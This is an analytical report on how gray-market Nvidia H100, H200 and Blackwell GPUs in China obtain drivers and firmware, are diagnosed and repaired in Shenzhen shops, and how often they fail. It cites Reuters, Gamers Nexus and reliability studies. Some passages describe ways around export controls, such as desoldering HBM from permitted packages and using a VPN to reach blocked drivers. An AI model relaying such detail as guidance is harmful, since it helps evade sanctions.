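Some parts of these servers have an external root of trust, a separate chip that checks a component's firmware before the component runs it. The DGX H100 release notes list one for the BMC and another for the motherboard's start-up firmware.

Makers sign firmware mainly for security. Without signing, someone who broke into a server could plant altered firmware that would survive even if the owner wiped the disks and reinstalled the operating system. Cloud companies worry about this in particular because they rent the same machine to one customer after another. Signing also stops owners from changing limits that the maker has built into a product.

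Because Nvidia signs its firmware, gray-market owners can't fix a firmware bug themselves or hire someone in Shenzhen to do it, so they depend on Nvidia to keep releasing firmware for that model. But the signature shows only that the file is genuine, not that the person installing it is entitled to support, so an authentic update should install on a smuggled H100 just as it does on a lawful one. Signing also gives some protection against tampered firmware to a buyer who doesn't know which middlemen handled the server on its way to China.

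### How long an old version lasts

A server that ships with working firmware can run on it for years, as long as the rest of its hardware and software stays the same.

Nvidia's release history suggests that GPU firmware changes fairly slowly. The DGX guide for version 26.07.2 and the earlier *Version 26.03.2* list the same firmware file for the part of the server that holds the GPUs. The file name contains the number 251020, which looks like the date 20 October 2025. If the version numbers stand for March and July 2026, an owner who installed that firmware when it came out would have missed no GPU firmware updates for about nine months. Nvidia did change the motherboard firmware between the two editions.

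According to Nvidia's manual for the switches in rack-scale systems, some components likewise don't need an update at every release (Nvidia). Lawful operators also have reasons to delay updates. A server can't do useful work during an update, and the March guide gives about 85 minutes for updating the tray with the main processors if the parts are updated one after another.

A company may still have to update eventually, for example to run new software. The newest version of its training software may require a newer driver, which may require newer firmware. The company can delay the update by keeping its existing software, but it then misses any speed gains and may need extra work to run new models.

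Owners also need updates to fix security flaws. In September 2025, Nvidia's *Security Bulletin* (2025) told owners of DGX and HGX systems to install an update for flaws in the BMC and in its counterpart on the GPU board, and directed them to Nvidia's page of developer tools for the download. An owner who couldn't get the update could lower the risk by keeping the management controllers on a separate network that outsiders can't reach. That may be good enough for a company that trains models in its own building, but less so for one that rents its servers to strangers.

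A repair can also make a firmware update necessary. A replacement board may arrive with a different firmware version from the rest of the server, and because Nvidia tests and releases the firmware for these components as a set, the owner may need the complete package to make the versions match. Firmware access therefore matters more as chips age, since an owner who has never needed an update may need one after the first big repair.

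Rack-scale systems are much harder to maintain. Nvidia lists ten groups of update files for the GB200, the GB300's predecessor, covering management controllers, network adapters, switches, power shelves and other parts. The switch components alone must be updated in a set order, followed by a power cycle. Someone who can look after ten eight-GPU servers may therefore struggle with one of these racks, and a mistake could idle all 72 GPUs.

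### Reported trouble on smuggled chips

No English-language report appears to document a smuggled Nvidia chip that failed to work because its owner couldn't get a driver or firmware. Chinese-language forums may contain such cases, and companies with banned servers have little reason to publicize their problems. But many people, including repairers, have described this trade to journalists, and the faults they describe are in the hardware. The repair services that BNN Bloomberg lists include software testing but no firmware work.

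There is a little evidence that owners can get drivers without Nvidia's support. People have seen Nvidia's monitoring software running on banned chips in China, and that software normally requires a working driver.

Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China* seems to go further than Nvidia did. Citing Reuters, it reports that Nvidia warned that running restricted products without "firmware and software updates" is a nonstarter. The statement Reuters quoted mentions approved software, but not firmware or updates.

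So the claim that missing software makes smuggled chips unusable rests mainly on Nvidia's word, and Nvidia's own download pages count against it.

### Licensed software

Nvidia does restrict access to some software. The clearest example is vGPU, which divides a GPU among several virtual machines so that a company can give many employees or customers a share of one chip. Buyers must prove their purchase to enter the licensing portal where they download its drivers, although Nvidia also offers a free 90-day evaluation to anyone who registers.

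The software limits the GPU's capability until the virtual machine gets a licence from a licence server, according to Nvidia's licensing guide. The virtual machine requests the licence when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. Customers with a support contract also get updates and direct contact with Nvidia's technical staff (Nvidia).

An existing licence can keep working after Nvidia ends support. Nvidia ended support and downloads for an older type of licence server on 31 July 2023, but according to its notice, servers that customers had already installed continued to run in read-only mode. Owners could still use the licences on those servers but got no more bug fixes or security updates.

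None of this matters much for training large models, because a training job normally uses whole GPUs, often thousands of them. It matters more to a cloud company that wants to rent out slices of a GPU. Nvidia also sells a broader subscription, AI Enterprise, which bundles tested versions of AI software with support. Much of that software has free or open-source equivalents, which China's AI companies are used to working with.

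### What happened in Russia

Russia offers a rough test of what customers lose when Nvidia leaves a country. Nvidia stopped shipping products there in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and announced about six months later that it would close its remaining offices (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Stops All Activity in Russia, Shutting Offices*). In July 2022, it also stopped renewing Russian customers' licences for its proprietary software, according to *NVIDIA completely withdrew from Russia* (2022), a blog post about one of the company's quarterly reports.

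Russian cloud gaming companies had used Nvidia's vGPU software, formerly called Grid, to let several players share a server. Andreikovets, in *Nvidia no longer sells cloud gaming software licenses to Russian companies*, cited a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant that after the loss of licences, a server with two Nvidia cards could host only two players at once, down from eight. Prices for cloud gaming began to rise. The article also predicted that the supercomputers of Sberbank, Yandex and MTS might have problems, but a supercomputer that gives whole GPUs to each job has less need of Grid.

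The public drivers stayed available. Nvidia's *Download Drivers* (2022) shows a Russian-language security update for its GeForce gaming cards dated 6 December 2022, after Nvidia withdrew from Russia. Russian speakers in other countries would have used it too, so the page doesn't prove that people in Russia could download it.

A short interruption two years later gives better evidence. On 23 October 2024, people in Russia and Belarus found they could not download GeForce drivers from Nvidia's website. Volokita (2024) reported in *Nvidia blocks access to video card driver updates for users from Russia* that downloads still worked through a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Access returned the next day. www1.ru's *Users in Russia and Belarus Can Again Download Nvidia Drivers* (2024) attributed the failure to a probable technical error. The complaints suggest that Russians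 had been getting drivers from the site without much difficulty until then, even though Nvidia had stopped shipping to Russia more than two years earlier.

These reports concern gaming cards, and Nvidia never said it meant to cut Russia off from its drivers, so the reports can't show how well a deliberate block would work. But software that needed a licence became worse when Nvidia left Russia, while users could still get the free drivers, which fits Nvidia's documents. Nvidia has more reason to keep drivers available in China, where it still has many lawful customers.

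### Finding a fault

When something goes wrong in a GPU server, Nvidia's driver usually writes a numbered error, called an Xid, to the system log. Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage*, a public guide, lists the most common Xids in data centers and how to respond to each. Xid 94, for example, means the GPU has contained a memory error, and the owner need only restart the affected program and reset the GPU when convenient. Xid 79 means the GPU "has fallen off the bus", so the server can no longer communicate with it. In that case, the guide advises taking the server out of use and reporting the problem to the company that supplied it.

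The guide covers 14 error codes. For five, it directs the owner more or less straight to the vendor, and for three more it may call for Nvidia's field diagnostic. The other six need no action or start with something the owner can do alone, such as restarting or checking the connections. An unsupported owner can deal with many everyday errors by following Nvidia's instructions, but those instructions aren't enough for some of the serious ones.

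DCGM, Nvidia's everyday testing tool, is easy to get. Dell's *PowerEdge* installation guide links to copies on Nvidia's developer site and on GitHub, the public code-sharing site. DCGM has short, medium and long tests. The long one takes around 30 minutes and puts the whole system under heavy load, so it is useful for checking a second-hand server before buying it.

The field diagnostic is more restricted. Nvidia calls it the authoritative tool for judging a GPU's health, and tells owners to ask their system vendor when and how to run it. It checks the GPU's arithmetic, its data transfers and all the memory that programs can use. The tool's manual, Nvidia's *HW Field Diag* (2023), is public but of little use without the program. It explains that each test produces a log file whose name includes the result and the board's serial number.

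An owner who can't get the field diagnostic can still test a suspect GPU by moving it to another machine. If the fault moves with it, the GPU is probably faulty. Nvidia recommends the same check to lawful customers. The swap is easy with a plug-in card but much more work in an eight-GPU server, where the GPUs sit on a shared board under heavy coolers. It also requires a second machine, so it is easier for a large owner than for a university with one server.

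### Engineers' help

Help from Nvidia's engineers is harder to replace than its downloads. The most complete support package in Nvidia's 2025 list includes help with GPU faults, software support, replacement of faulty networking equipment and a technical account manager (a named person at Nvidia who follows the customer's problems). It covers GPUs on the shared boards of eight-GPU servers, from the H100 to the B300, as well as the GB200 and GB300. It doesn't cover plug-in cards, so neither gray-market buyers nor lawful owners of loose H100 cards would get these services under this package.

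Nvidia's support is most valuable in large clusters. In a typical training run, the GPUs each calculate their share of a step and then combine their results, and they all have to wait for the slowest machine. If 127 servers finish the exchange in one second and the last takes two, the exchange takes two seconds for all 128. One bad cable can therefore slow a cluster worth tens of millions of dollars without causing any obvious failure.

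Nvidia's triage guide describes how to track down such a problem with a free test program. The operator measures how fast pairs of servers exchange data, and every pair should get the same result. If one pair is slow, the operator tests each of the two servers with other partners, and the one that stays slow is probably the cause. The guide advises operators to record the results before putting a cluster to work, for later comparison.

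A good engineer can do all this without Nvidia, but it is hard to know what to try when the standard methods don't work. Nvidia has an advantage here because it sees the problems of customers all over the world, and its staff can read the driver's private source code and ask the people who designed the chip. An unsupported team might spend weeks on a problem that Nvidia has already solved for another customer.

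How much the lack of Nvidia's support matters depends on the owner. China's biggest AI companies have run large, lawfully bought Nvidia clusters for years, so they have experienced staff and can hire more. A smaller company or a university is in a weaker position, especially if the trader who sold it the servers has disappeared. Owners of rack-scale systems probably lose the most, because Nvidia sells a separate "Business Critical" support package for those machines that covers the firmware of the switches connecting each rack's 72 GPUs.

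### Replacement

Nvidia's statement is strongest on hardware, because a replacement GPU, unlike software, can't be downloaded. A lawful owner with a faulty GPU applies for a return merchandise authorisation (RMA), under which the maker takes back the part and replaces it.

Under Nvidia's *RMA Process* (2023), the owner of a faulty GPU runs a script that comes with the Linux driver to collect the system's logs, and then runs the field diagnostic. If the GPU passes the diagnostic, or is too broken to run it, the owner has to describe the failure in detail and show that the cause isn't a loose power cable, a badly seated card or another part of the server. The fault must also occur with error correction switched on in the GPU's memory. A customer under warranty who meets these requirements can expect a replacement GPU.

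An owner of smuggled chips can collect the logs but may be unable to get the field diagnostic. Applying to Nvidia would also reveal the diversion, because the company would learn the chip's serial number.

Lawful customers also benefit when others return GPUs, because Nvidia uses the returns to find the root causes of failures and improve later products. If a batch of boards turns out to have a weak component, Nvidia can warn the customers it knows about and replace the boards before they fail. A gray-market owner may learn of the defect only after several GPUs fail in the same way, and must then pay for repairs or buy replacements at gray-market prices.

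## Who repairs the chips, and where do spare parts come from?

Owners whose chips fail can turn to independent repair shops in Shenzhen, the center of China's electronics trade. Most public information about these shops comes from two of them, which spoke anonymously to Reuters for a July 2025 investigation that BNN Bloomberg published. They said about a dozen small firms were repairing advanced Nvidia chips.

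### The two Shenzhen shops

The larger shop grew out of a firm that had fixed Nvidia's gaming cards for 15 years. The firm started repairing AI chips in late 2024, and business was so good that its owners set up a separate company, which repairs up to 500 AI chips a month. It charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per GPU (about $1,400 to $2,800), depending on the problem. The second shop rented out GPUs until it switched to repairs in 2025. It says it can repair up to 200 a month and charges about 10% of a chip's original selling price. For a chip that sold for $30,000, that is $3,000, slightly above the first shop's top price.

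Both shops mostly fix H100s, along with A100s and other models. Repair shops generally offer software testing, fan repair, diagnosis and repair of faults in circuit boards and GPU memory, and replacement of broken parts. The larger shop's social media ads show a room with space for 256 servers, where it simulates customers' data centers to test its repairs. The room is probably not full of eight-GPU servers, because 256 of them would cost more than $70 million even at the price EarthMade allegedly paid in the United States.

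The reported volumes are believable. Five hundred repairs a month is about 20 per working day, which five or six technicians could manage if each repair took two hours. In TweakTown's *RTX 4090s are still melting*, the American shop NorthridgeFix reported repairing 200 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards a month, many with the same melted power connector.

But two anonymous firms aren't enough to describe the whole trade, and both gain from looking busy. Their figures are upper limits, and neither gave a success rate. Some of the 500 repairs may be as simple as a new fan. The count of a dozen firms comes from the same two shops. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips* seems to apply the larger shop's figure to all twelve firms to get its headline, although the only other shop with a known output handles less than half as many.

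There appears to be no later investigation of the trade in English or Chinese, so its size at the end of 2026 is unknown.

### Getting the GPU out of the server

H100s and H200s come as plug-in cards or as SXM modules, which screw onto the shared board of an eight-GPU server. Modules are harder to remove, but server makers publish instructions.

Lenovo's *Remove an H100/H200 GPU and heat sink module* describes the procedure for an air-cooled server. A trained technician takes out the power supplies, front fans and drives, then slides the GPU section onto a lift that can hold 181 kg. The technician fits a positioning jig over the module, loosens four screws in a set order with a torque screwdriver, and lifts the module out by hand. The job requires two people but no soldering or help from Nvidia.

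Water-cooled servers are harder to repair. Lenovo's *ThinkSystem SR780a V3 GPU Water Loop Service Guide* has a 39-page Chinese edition, *ThinkSystem SR780a V3 GPU 水迴路維修手冊*. The technician has to free the metal plates that carry water over the GPUs, clean off the old heat-conducting pads and fit new ones. The pads can't be reused and have an expiry date. Lenovo warns that the components around the processor are very delicate, and that a GPU may run slowly until the new pads settle. Lenovo's *Install front H100 GPU* also requires the company's special service kits. The kits are reusable, but an owner without Lenovo's support would first have to find one.

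The list of parts that customers can replace in Nvidia's (2025) service manual for its own DGX H100 and H200 servers includes fans, power supplies, drives, memory and network cards, but no GPUs. Nvidia tells customers to use only the replacements it supplies, and repeats this in the *DGX GB200 Service Manual* for its newer rack-scale machines. An unsupported owner can still follow the quite detailed instructions with parts from elsewhere. For example, a technician changing a fan should fit the new one within 30 seconds so that the server doesn't overheat. Nvidia also recommends a 20-minute stress test after any servicing.

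In all these manuals, the GPU module is a single part. Lenovo forbids technicians to separate it from its heat sink. Anyone who repairs the module itself must work without the maker's instructions.

### Finding the fault

No one seems to have published a step-by-step account of an H100 repair in Shenzhen, but the services on offer and other technicians' repair videos give a fair idea of the process.

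The shop would first check the error log and run test programs, then try the GPU in a working server, as Nvidia advises its customers. Testing an SXM module this way requires a matching server. Hobbyists have used adapters to run Nvidia's 2017 modules in ordinary computers, but one who spent months trying this with an H100 failed.

If the GPU won't start, the technician looks for visible damage and measures the board's power circuits. Steve Burke, who edits the American hardware channel Gamers Nexus, says the processor on a video card is rarely the part that fails. In ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China*, he blames small power parts that cost about three cents, usually a capacitor or a MOSFET. A MOSFET is an electronic switch, and graphics cards use sets of them to reduce the incoming voltage to the much lower level the processor needs.

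A cheap part can destroy an expensive one when it fails, though. Nasir, in *GPU surgeon attempts to rescue fatally bent RTX 4090*, describes a gaming card that came in with a melted power connector. The technician found a shorted MOSFET and replaced it, and could see only after clearing the short that the processor was dead. The failed MOSFET had sent 12 volts straight into it. A shop may therefore do considerable work before it knows whether a GPU is worth saving.

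The same technician also repaired an H200 plug-in card, worth about $30,000, that wouldn't power on. According to 3DTested's *Troublesome 16-pin connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU*, someone had bent the pins in its power connector, probably by forcing the cable in. The technician soldered in pins from a spare connector, got them in the wrong order, and then found another short in the circuit that senses the cable. Removing one resistor bypassed that circuit, and the card came on. The technician sent it back untested because they had no suitable machine to run it under load, but the customer later said it worked. The repair returned a banned class of chip to service using a few spare pins and no help from Nvidia.

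### Taking off the processor

Some faults are in the solder under the processor. A grid of tiny solder balls connects the processor's package to the circuit board, and years of heating and cooling can crack them. A shop can remelt the solder in place. It can also remove the package, replace the balls and solder it back on, a method called reballing.

Gamers Nexus' August 2025 documentary *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* shows a repair shop in Zhengzhou, nearly six hours from Shenzhen by high-speed train. The shop tests about 50 cards a day. Its owner, a repairer known online as Brother Zhang, said that replacing processors was one of the shop's main repairs and was easier than tracing faults on a board.

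The team filmed the shop turning a 24 GB RTX 4090 into a 48 GB card, which Nvidia doesn't make. The old board had already been through six repairs, so the technicians moved its valuable parts to a new one:

1. They heated the processor to 260°C for about five minutes and lifted it off.
2. They warmed the board from below and used hot air at almost 400°C to take off the memory chips one by one.
3. They cleaned the old solder from the chips, laid a metal template over them and poured in new solder balls, eight memory chips at a time.
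4. They soldered the old memory chips, and as many new ones again, to a new board with room for both.
5. They lined up the processor on the new board and heated it until the solder melted.
6. They let it cool, held a heat sink on by hand and switched on the power.

The card worked, and the job took about two hours. The shop reports a 99% success rate, though a remark in the film suggests that cards often fail to start on the first attempt.

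After a repair like this, an AI chip needs much longer testing than a gaming card. A bad joint may work when cold and fail when hot, and a GPU that runs well alone may still have a faulty link to other GPUs. This is presumably why the Shenzhen company advertises its server room.

### Can a shop replace HBM?

A technician probably can't replace failed memory on an H100 the way they could on an RTX 4090. Each memory chip on a 4090 is a separate part on the circuit board, so a technician can replace it using hot air. The H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is inside the processor's package. *Tackling Key HBM and Advanced Packaging Bottlenecks for the AI Era* (An and Zhao, 2026) describes HBM as a vertical stack of memory chips on a silicon interposer, a layer whose fine wiring connects the stack to the processor.

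In a package like this, the chips join the interposer through microbumps, and the interposer joins the base of the package through somewhat larger bumps, according to *PlaceIT* (2025), a paper on connecting chips within a package. The solder balls that a repair shop replaces are underneath that base, so reballing doesn't replace the joints that hold the memory.

The joints are also extremely small. *Machine-learning based methodologies for 3d x-ray measurement, characterization and optimization* (2021) describes test stacks like those in HBM, with bumps 20 micrometres wide, much thinner than a human hair, and 40 micrometres apart. Heat and pressure bonded the chips, a layer of resin surrounded the bumps, and inspecting the result required a 3D X-ray microscope. One stack of HBM3E, the type in the H200, has more than a thousand wires, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*. To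 replace a stack, a technician would have to break it free of the resin without harming the processor or the other stacks, clean all the contacts, and align a new stack to within a few micrometres.

The shop also can't open the memory stack and replace one layer. An unrecoverable defect in one memory chip ruins the whole stack, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*.

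Even factories seem to find it easier to scrap such packages than to repair them. In *CATCH* (2025), a model of the cost of making multi-chip packages, a bad chip that slips through testing wastes the good chips assembled with it. Figures in *Embodied Emissions of 2.5D and 3D Scaling in Chipletized GPUs* (2026) imply that about 11% of packages for its baseline accelerator, which also uses HBM, fail during final assembly. If bad stacks were easy to replace, manufacturers could save a lot of money by replacing them.

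There is one reported case of Chinese companies removing HBM from finished packages. The SemiWiki forum post *Hei, where did you learn that trick Faraday?* quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis on a scheme to get around the American ban on selling loose HBM to China. A supplier packaged HBM2E, an older type, with a cheap processor that the rules allowed, and the buyers then desoldered the memory. SemiAnalysis suspected that the packages used weak, low-temperature solder so that they would come apart easily, but Nvidia has no reason to build an H100 that way.

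Some press reports and advertisements claim that repair shops can replace HBM. Notebookcheck lists "HBM replacement" among the Shenzhen shops' jobs and cites Reuters, but Reuters mentions only the diagnosis and repair of memory faults. Ensei's *Datacenter GPU Repair*, an advertisement by a Hong Kong company with a workshop in Japan, offers to replace individual HBM stacks on H100s and H200s through "BGA rework". That term normally means work on the solder balls under the package, which wouldn't release a single stack. Ensei doesn't explain how it replaces the stacks, and no independent test appears to support its claim.

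The shops may still fix some faults that look like bad memory, because a cracked joint under the package or an unstable power supply can also cause memory errors. Nvidia's data-center GPUs also have spare rows of memory that can replace faulty ones after a reset. If a memory stack itself has failed, the shop would have to replace the entire package, including the processor, with one from another H100.

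The chances of an independent repair on an H100 or H200 are roughly as follows. Those for the last three faults are inferred from how the packages are built and from work on gaming cards.

| Fault | Repair | Can an independent shop do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Failed fan or server power supply | Swap the part | Yes, and so can the owner |
| Dried-out thermal paste or pads | Clean and replace | Yes |
| Bent or burnt connector | Solder in new pins or a new connector | Usually |
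| Failed MOSFET or capacitor | Replace it | Usually, if the processor has survived |
| Cracked solder under the package | Melt it again or reball | Probably, at some risk to the chip |
| Dead processor | Transplant a whole package | Perhaps, if the shop has a donor |
| Dead HBM stack | Transplant a whole package | Perhaps; replacing only the stack is very unlikely |

### Where the parts come from

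Most spare parts are easy to get in China. Burke told ChinaTalk that Chinese suppliers provide nearly everything on a graphics card except the processor, including the circuit board, the cooler and the power components. Ensei advertises its access to Chinese parts suppliers to attract foreign customers to its workshop. The scarce part is the package that holds the processor and HBM, and only Nvidia sells new ones.

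Repair shops salvage what they can from dead or surplus boards, known as donor boards. Brother Zhang's shop keeps spare parts from all kinds of cards, and Chinese sellers offer dead gaming cards on the second-hand marketplace Xianyu. According to KOCPC's *Failed Challenge to Spot the Flaw!* (2026), Brother Zhang exposed one Xianyu listing, an RTX 4080 for 1,000 yuan, as a fake.

Boards without processors also circulate. Tom's Hardware's *Repair wizard converts an RTX 4080 into 4080 Super using BGA magic* describes a technician who moved the processor and memory of a 4080 Super to an ordinary 4080 board from China. Whoever stripped the board had warped it badly, so the technician first had to flatten it under weights on a hot plate. The technician also had to move the chip that stores the card's firmware so that the processor and board would match.

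Repair shops buy new RTX 4090 boards online, so they don't need donor boards. A Chinese manufacturer builds the new boards with space for twice the memory. Gamers Nexus reports that the finished 48 GB cards sell for at least 20,000 yuan (about $2,800). Customers order ten or twenty at a time, often to run language models on servers.

Demand is strong enough that one buyer drives around the western United States paying $2,000 for each used 4090, then gets them into China at a profit of just under $300 each. Gamers Nexus understands that some buyers ship only the circuit board, because coolers are easy to find in China.

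Factory rejects may be another source of parts. Chinese plants assemble many of Nvidia's products, and someone at one of them told Gamers Nexus that boards that fail Nvidia's quality checks sometimes stay in China, where someone salvages the processor and memory. Vinci Chow, an economist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, has an accelerator with one faulty link. Burke thinks someone assembled it from defective units and spares. The evidence is one accelerator and an account from one anonymous factory, so rejects could supply few parts or many.

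A shop can rebuild H100 modules from failed ones only if they failed in different ways. Suppose that of 100 failed modules, 70 have a ruined board but a good processor package, and 30 have a ruined package but a good board. Swapping packages could rebuild at most 30 modules, leaving 40 good packages without a board. If Burke is right that processors rarely fail, shops would run short of good boards. A manufacturer solved that problem for the 4090 by making new boards, but there is no public evidence that anyone makes them for H100 modules.

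### From gaming cards to data-center modules

The Zhengzhou shop shows that Chinese repairers can remove a large processor, reball it and get it working on a different board. These skills are uncommon in the United States. Burke doesn't know of any American shop that adds memory to cards, and Gamers Nexus thinks high labour costs are a major reason.

Plug-in AI cards are similar enough to gaming cards that much of this experience should carry over. The H200 card with the bent pins used the same type of power connector that melts on RTX 4090s. The larger shop Reuters described also moved from gaming cards to AI chips within months, although Reuters didn't say how many of those chips were modules.

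Modules are less familiar to repair shops and have their own connectors. An H100 module draws up to 700 watts, so a poor joint or a badly fitted heat sink is more likely to cause a failure. The processor package is also larger than a gaming card's and contains several stacks of HBM, so uneven heating could damage joints that no shop can reach.

Repairers also have less information about modules. Brother Zhang's shop works from circuit diagrams, which are available for older gaming cards but take a while to appear for new ones. It can't repair Intel's cards because it has neither the information nor the experience. Many companies make boards for gaming cards, so diagrams and spare boards can leak from many places, but Nvidia controls its data-center modules much more tightly. A shop that gets hundreds of faulty H100s can partly make up for the missing information by comparing dead modules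 with working ones.

A mistake is also far more expensive. Gamers Nexus's sources said eight-GPU systems would be hard to service, but thought a buyer could get a separate warranty on a plug-in card, even in China.

### Repair or replace?

At the reported prices, a repair is nearly always worth trying. The American reseller BuyDirectNY lists a new H100 module for about $40,000 (*NVIDIA H100 SXM5 80GB AI Accelerator Module*), while the larger Shenzhen shop charges at most $2,800 to repair a broken one.

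If the shop charges its full $2,800 even when a repair fails, trying a repair first costs an average of $2,800 + (1 − p) × $40,000, where p is the chance of success. Replacing the module straight away costs $40,000, so trying a repair first is cheaper on average if p is above 7%. With a 50% chance of success, it saves the owner about $17,000 on average.

A repaired chip may not last as long as a new one. If it lasts half as long, it is worth only $20,000 to the owner, and the repair needs a 14% chance of success to break even. The rest of the server may also stand idle during the repair. Eight modules at $40,000 each, spread over four years, cost about $220 a day, so two idle weeks add about $3,100 and raise the break-even chance to about 30%. But waiting for a new module can take longer, since Ensei quotes one to two weeks for a repair and two to eight for a replacement.

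Ensei's own prices are higher, at $2,000 to $8,000, with HBM work at the upper end. Even at $8,000, repairing a $40,000 module is worth paying for if the repair has a one-in-five chance of lasting. Ensei says it charges only a $350 diagnostic fee if it can't fix the fault, and guarantees its repairs for 90 days.

Buying legal chips instead was already expensive in 2025. Industry sources told Reuters that year that a server with eight H20s would probably cost more than 1 million yuan, enough for at least 50 repairs at the larger shop's prices. Replacement has become even less attractive since then. The shop's highest 2025 fee is less than 3% of the October 2026 gray-market price of an H200, though repairers may well have raised their prices too.

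Repair makes less financial sense for old A100s, which are worth much less and may soon fail again. Large owners have an advantage with any model because they can keep a few spare modules, use one to restart a server the same day, and wait for the shop to fix the broken one.

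## How fast do the chips fail, and can repair keep up?

Estimates of how often Nvidia's data-center GPUs fail run from under 1% a year to about 50%. Much of the gap arises because some sources count every fault that stops a job, while others count only the chips that operators had to replace. There appears to be no published failure rate for smuggled chips, so an estimate has to start with fleets whose owners could get support from Nvidia.

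### Faults that clear and faults that don't

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* that Meta's engineers separate transient faults from permanent ones. A transient fault, such as a memory error or a brief break in a network link, can stop a job, but the hardware then works again. A permanent fault needs a repair or a new part.

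Many memory faults are temporary because the GPU can work around them, using methods Nvidia lists for its last three generations of data-center chips. The GPU corrects single flipped bits. If it can't correct an error, it tries to end only the affected program and stops using the faulty area of memory. At the next reset, it replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare. An A100 or H100 can do this up to 512 times, though the spares in one part of the memory may run out sooner.

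The clearest comparison of chip errors with chip replacements comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the logs of 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days. The A100s had 14,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced four of the chips. The H100s had 1,821 critical errors, and the operators replaced two of the chips. More than half of the A100 errors were invalid memory accesses, which faulty user programs can also cause. In one incident, an uncorrectable memory error took an H100's server out of use for 19 hours, but a reset fixed the problem.

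Some faults are harder to classify because the GPU keeps running, but slowly or with wrong results. On one large Meta training job, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted numbers to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. An unsupported owner could easily keep such a chip in service for months without noticing the fault.

### What large fleets have recorded

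Meta's 2024 log of training its Llama 3 model gives a much higher rate than Delta's replacements do. Meta used up to 16,384 H100s for 54 days and had 419 unexpected interruptions, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report by Lablup, whose software manages GPU clusters. *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, in Tom's Hardware, attributed about half of the interruptions to GPUs and their memory. That makes roughly 210 interruptions in about 2,400 GPU-years, or 9 per 100 GPUs per year. This would be the rate at which GPUs died only if every one of those interruptions ended with a dead GPU, which is very unlikely.

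Meta's failure rate later fell. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. It attributes 214 of 678 interruptions to the GPUs' memory, processors or temperature parts. If each server held eight GPUs, that is about 3 such interruptions per 100 GPUs per year. The true figure is somewhat higher, because some interruptions listed under the server's internal connections also involved GPUs. HBM replaced faulty processors as the leading cause after Meta's engineers fixed specific problems and pulled misbehaving GPUs out of service quickly.

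In 2025, Lablup recorded ten GPU faults in 55 days on a cluster of 504 Blackwell B200s. Nvidia's standard response to each is to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server, so the count is little help in estimating how many B200s fail permanently.

| Fleet | What the operators counted | Per 100 GPUs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3 job, up to 16,384 H100s | Interruptions blamed on GPUs | About 9 |
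| Meta's later job, about 32,000 GPUs | Interruptions blamed on GPUs | About 3 |
| B200 cluster, 504 GPUs | GPU faults | About 13 |
| Delta, 448 A100s | GPUs replaced | About 0.4 |
| Delta, 608 H100s | GPUs replaced | About 0.8 |

Only the two Delta rows measure dead chips, and they rest on six replacements. Sampling error alone means the H100 rate could be anywhere between about 0.1% and 3%. Delta's GPUs were also used more lightly than most, busy only about half the time, and heavier use probably wears chips out faster. Meta swapped GPUs about three times as often on one of its two A100 research clusters as on the other, though the designs were nearly the same. Kokolis and colleagues think the jobs on the cluster with more swaps may have been more demanding.

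Replacement counts from bigger fleets would help, but researchers usually publish error counts instead. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), for example, compares how often 10,693 A100s in three supercomputers logged memory errors.

### Failures soon after installation

Hardware often fails in its first weeks. Dylan Patel, who heads SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that operators have to remove around 15% of the Blackwell GPUs they deploy. Some only need plugging back in, while others go back to Nvidia or its partners. The figure is a spoken estimate, but SemiAnalysis tests more than 40 cloud companies, so it should have a fair idea.

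Delta's early losses were much smaller. In an earlier draft of the Delta study, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found serious memory errors on six of 848 GPUs, mostly during the testing phase, and assumed that the operators had replaced them. A single GPU produced 99% of the errors that the hardware failed to contain. Testing is therefore worthwhile, because removing a few bad chips eliminates most of the problems.

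Lawful owners get help from vendors at this stage. The team behind the open language model OLMo 2 found problems such as badly seated cables when it first tested its clusters, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) calls the hardware vendors "indispensable" during that period. But a good team can achieve a lot by itself. Engineers at the Chinese phone maker vivo, which built its own cluster of thousands of GPUs, cut the daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by targeting recurring faults, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025).

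A buyer of smuggled servers has to deal with early failures itself or get the seller to do so. Epoch AI's estimates imply that smugglers brought about 140,000 Blackwell chips into China in 2025. If 15% needed attention on arrival, 21,000 chips would be affected, although many would need only reseating.

### The repair trade's figure

People in the Chinese industry gave Reuters a much worse estimate, BNN Bloomberg reported. They said an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs a repair, depending on workload and maintenance. If failures came at a steady pace, 20% to 50% of chips would need a repair each year. They also said that some H100s and A100s in China had been running around the clock for years and were failing more often as a result.

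This figure may be so far from Delta's 0.8% partly because a chip that needs repair isn't necessarily dead, and the shops' work includes jobs as small as fixing a fan. Repairers also see only broken chips, so they may overestimate how often chips break. Still, the figure is roughly in line with at least one operator's experience. IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI clusters, with many faults needing the vendor, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). That is 24% to 60% a year, though it presumably includes much more hardware than GPUs.

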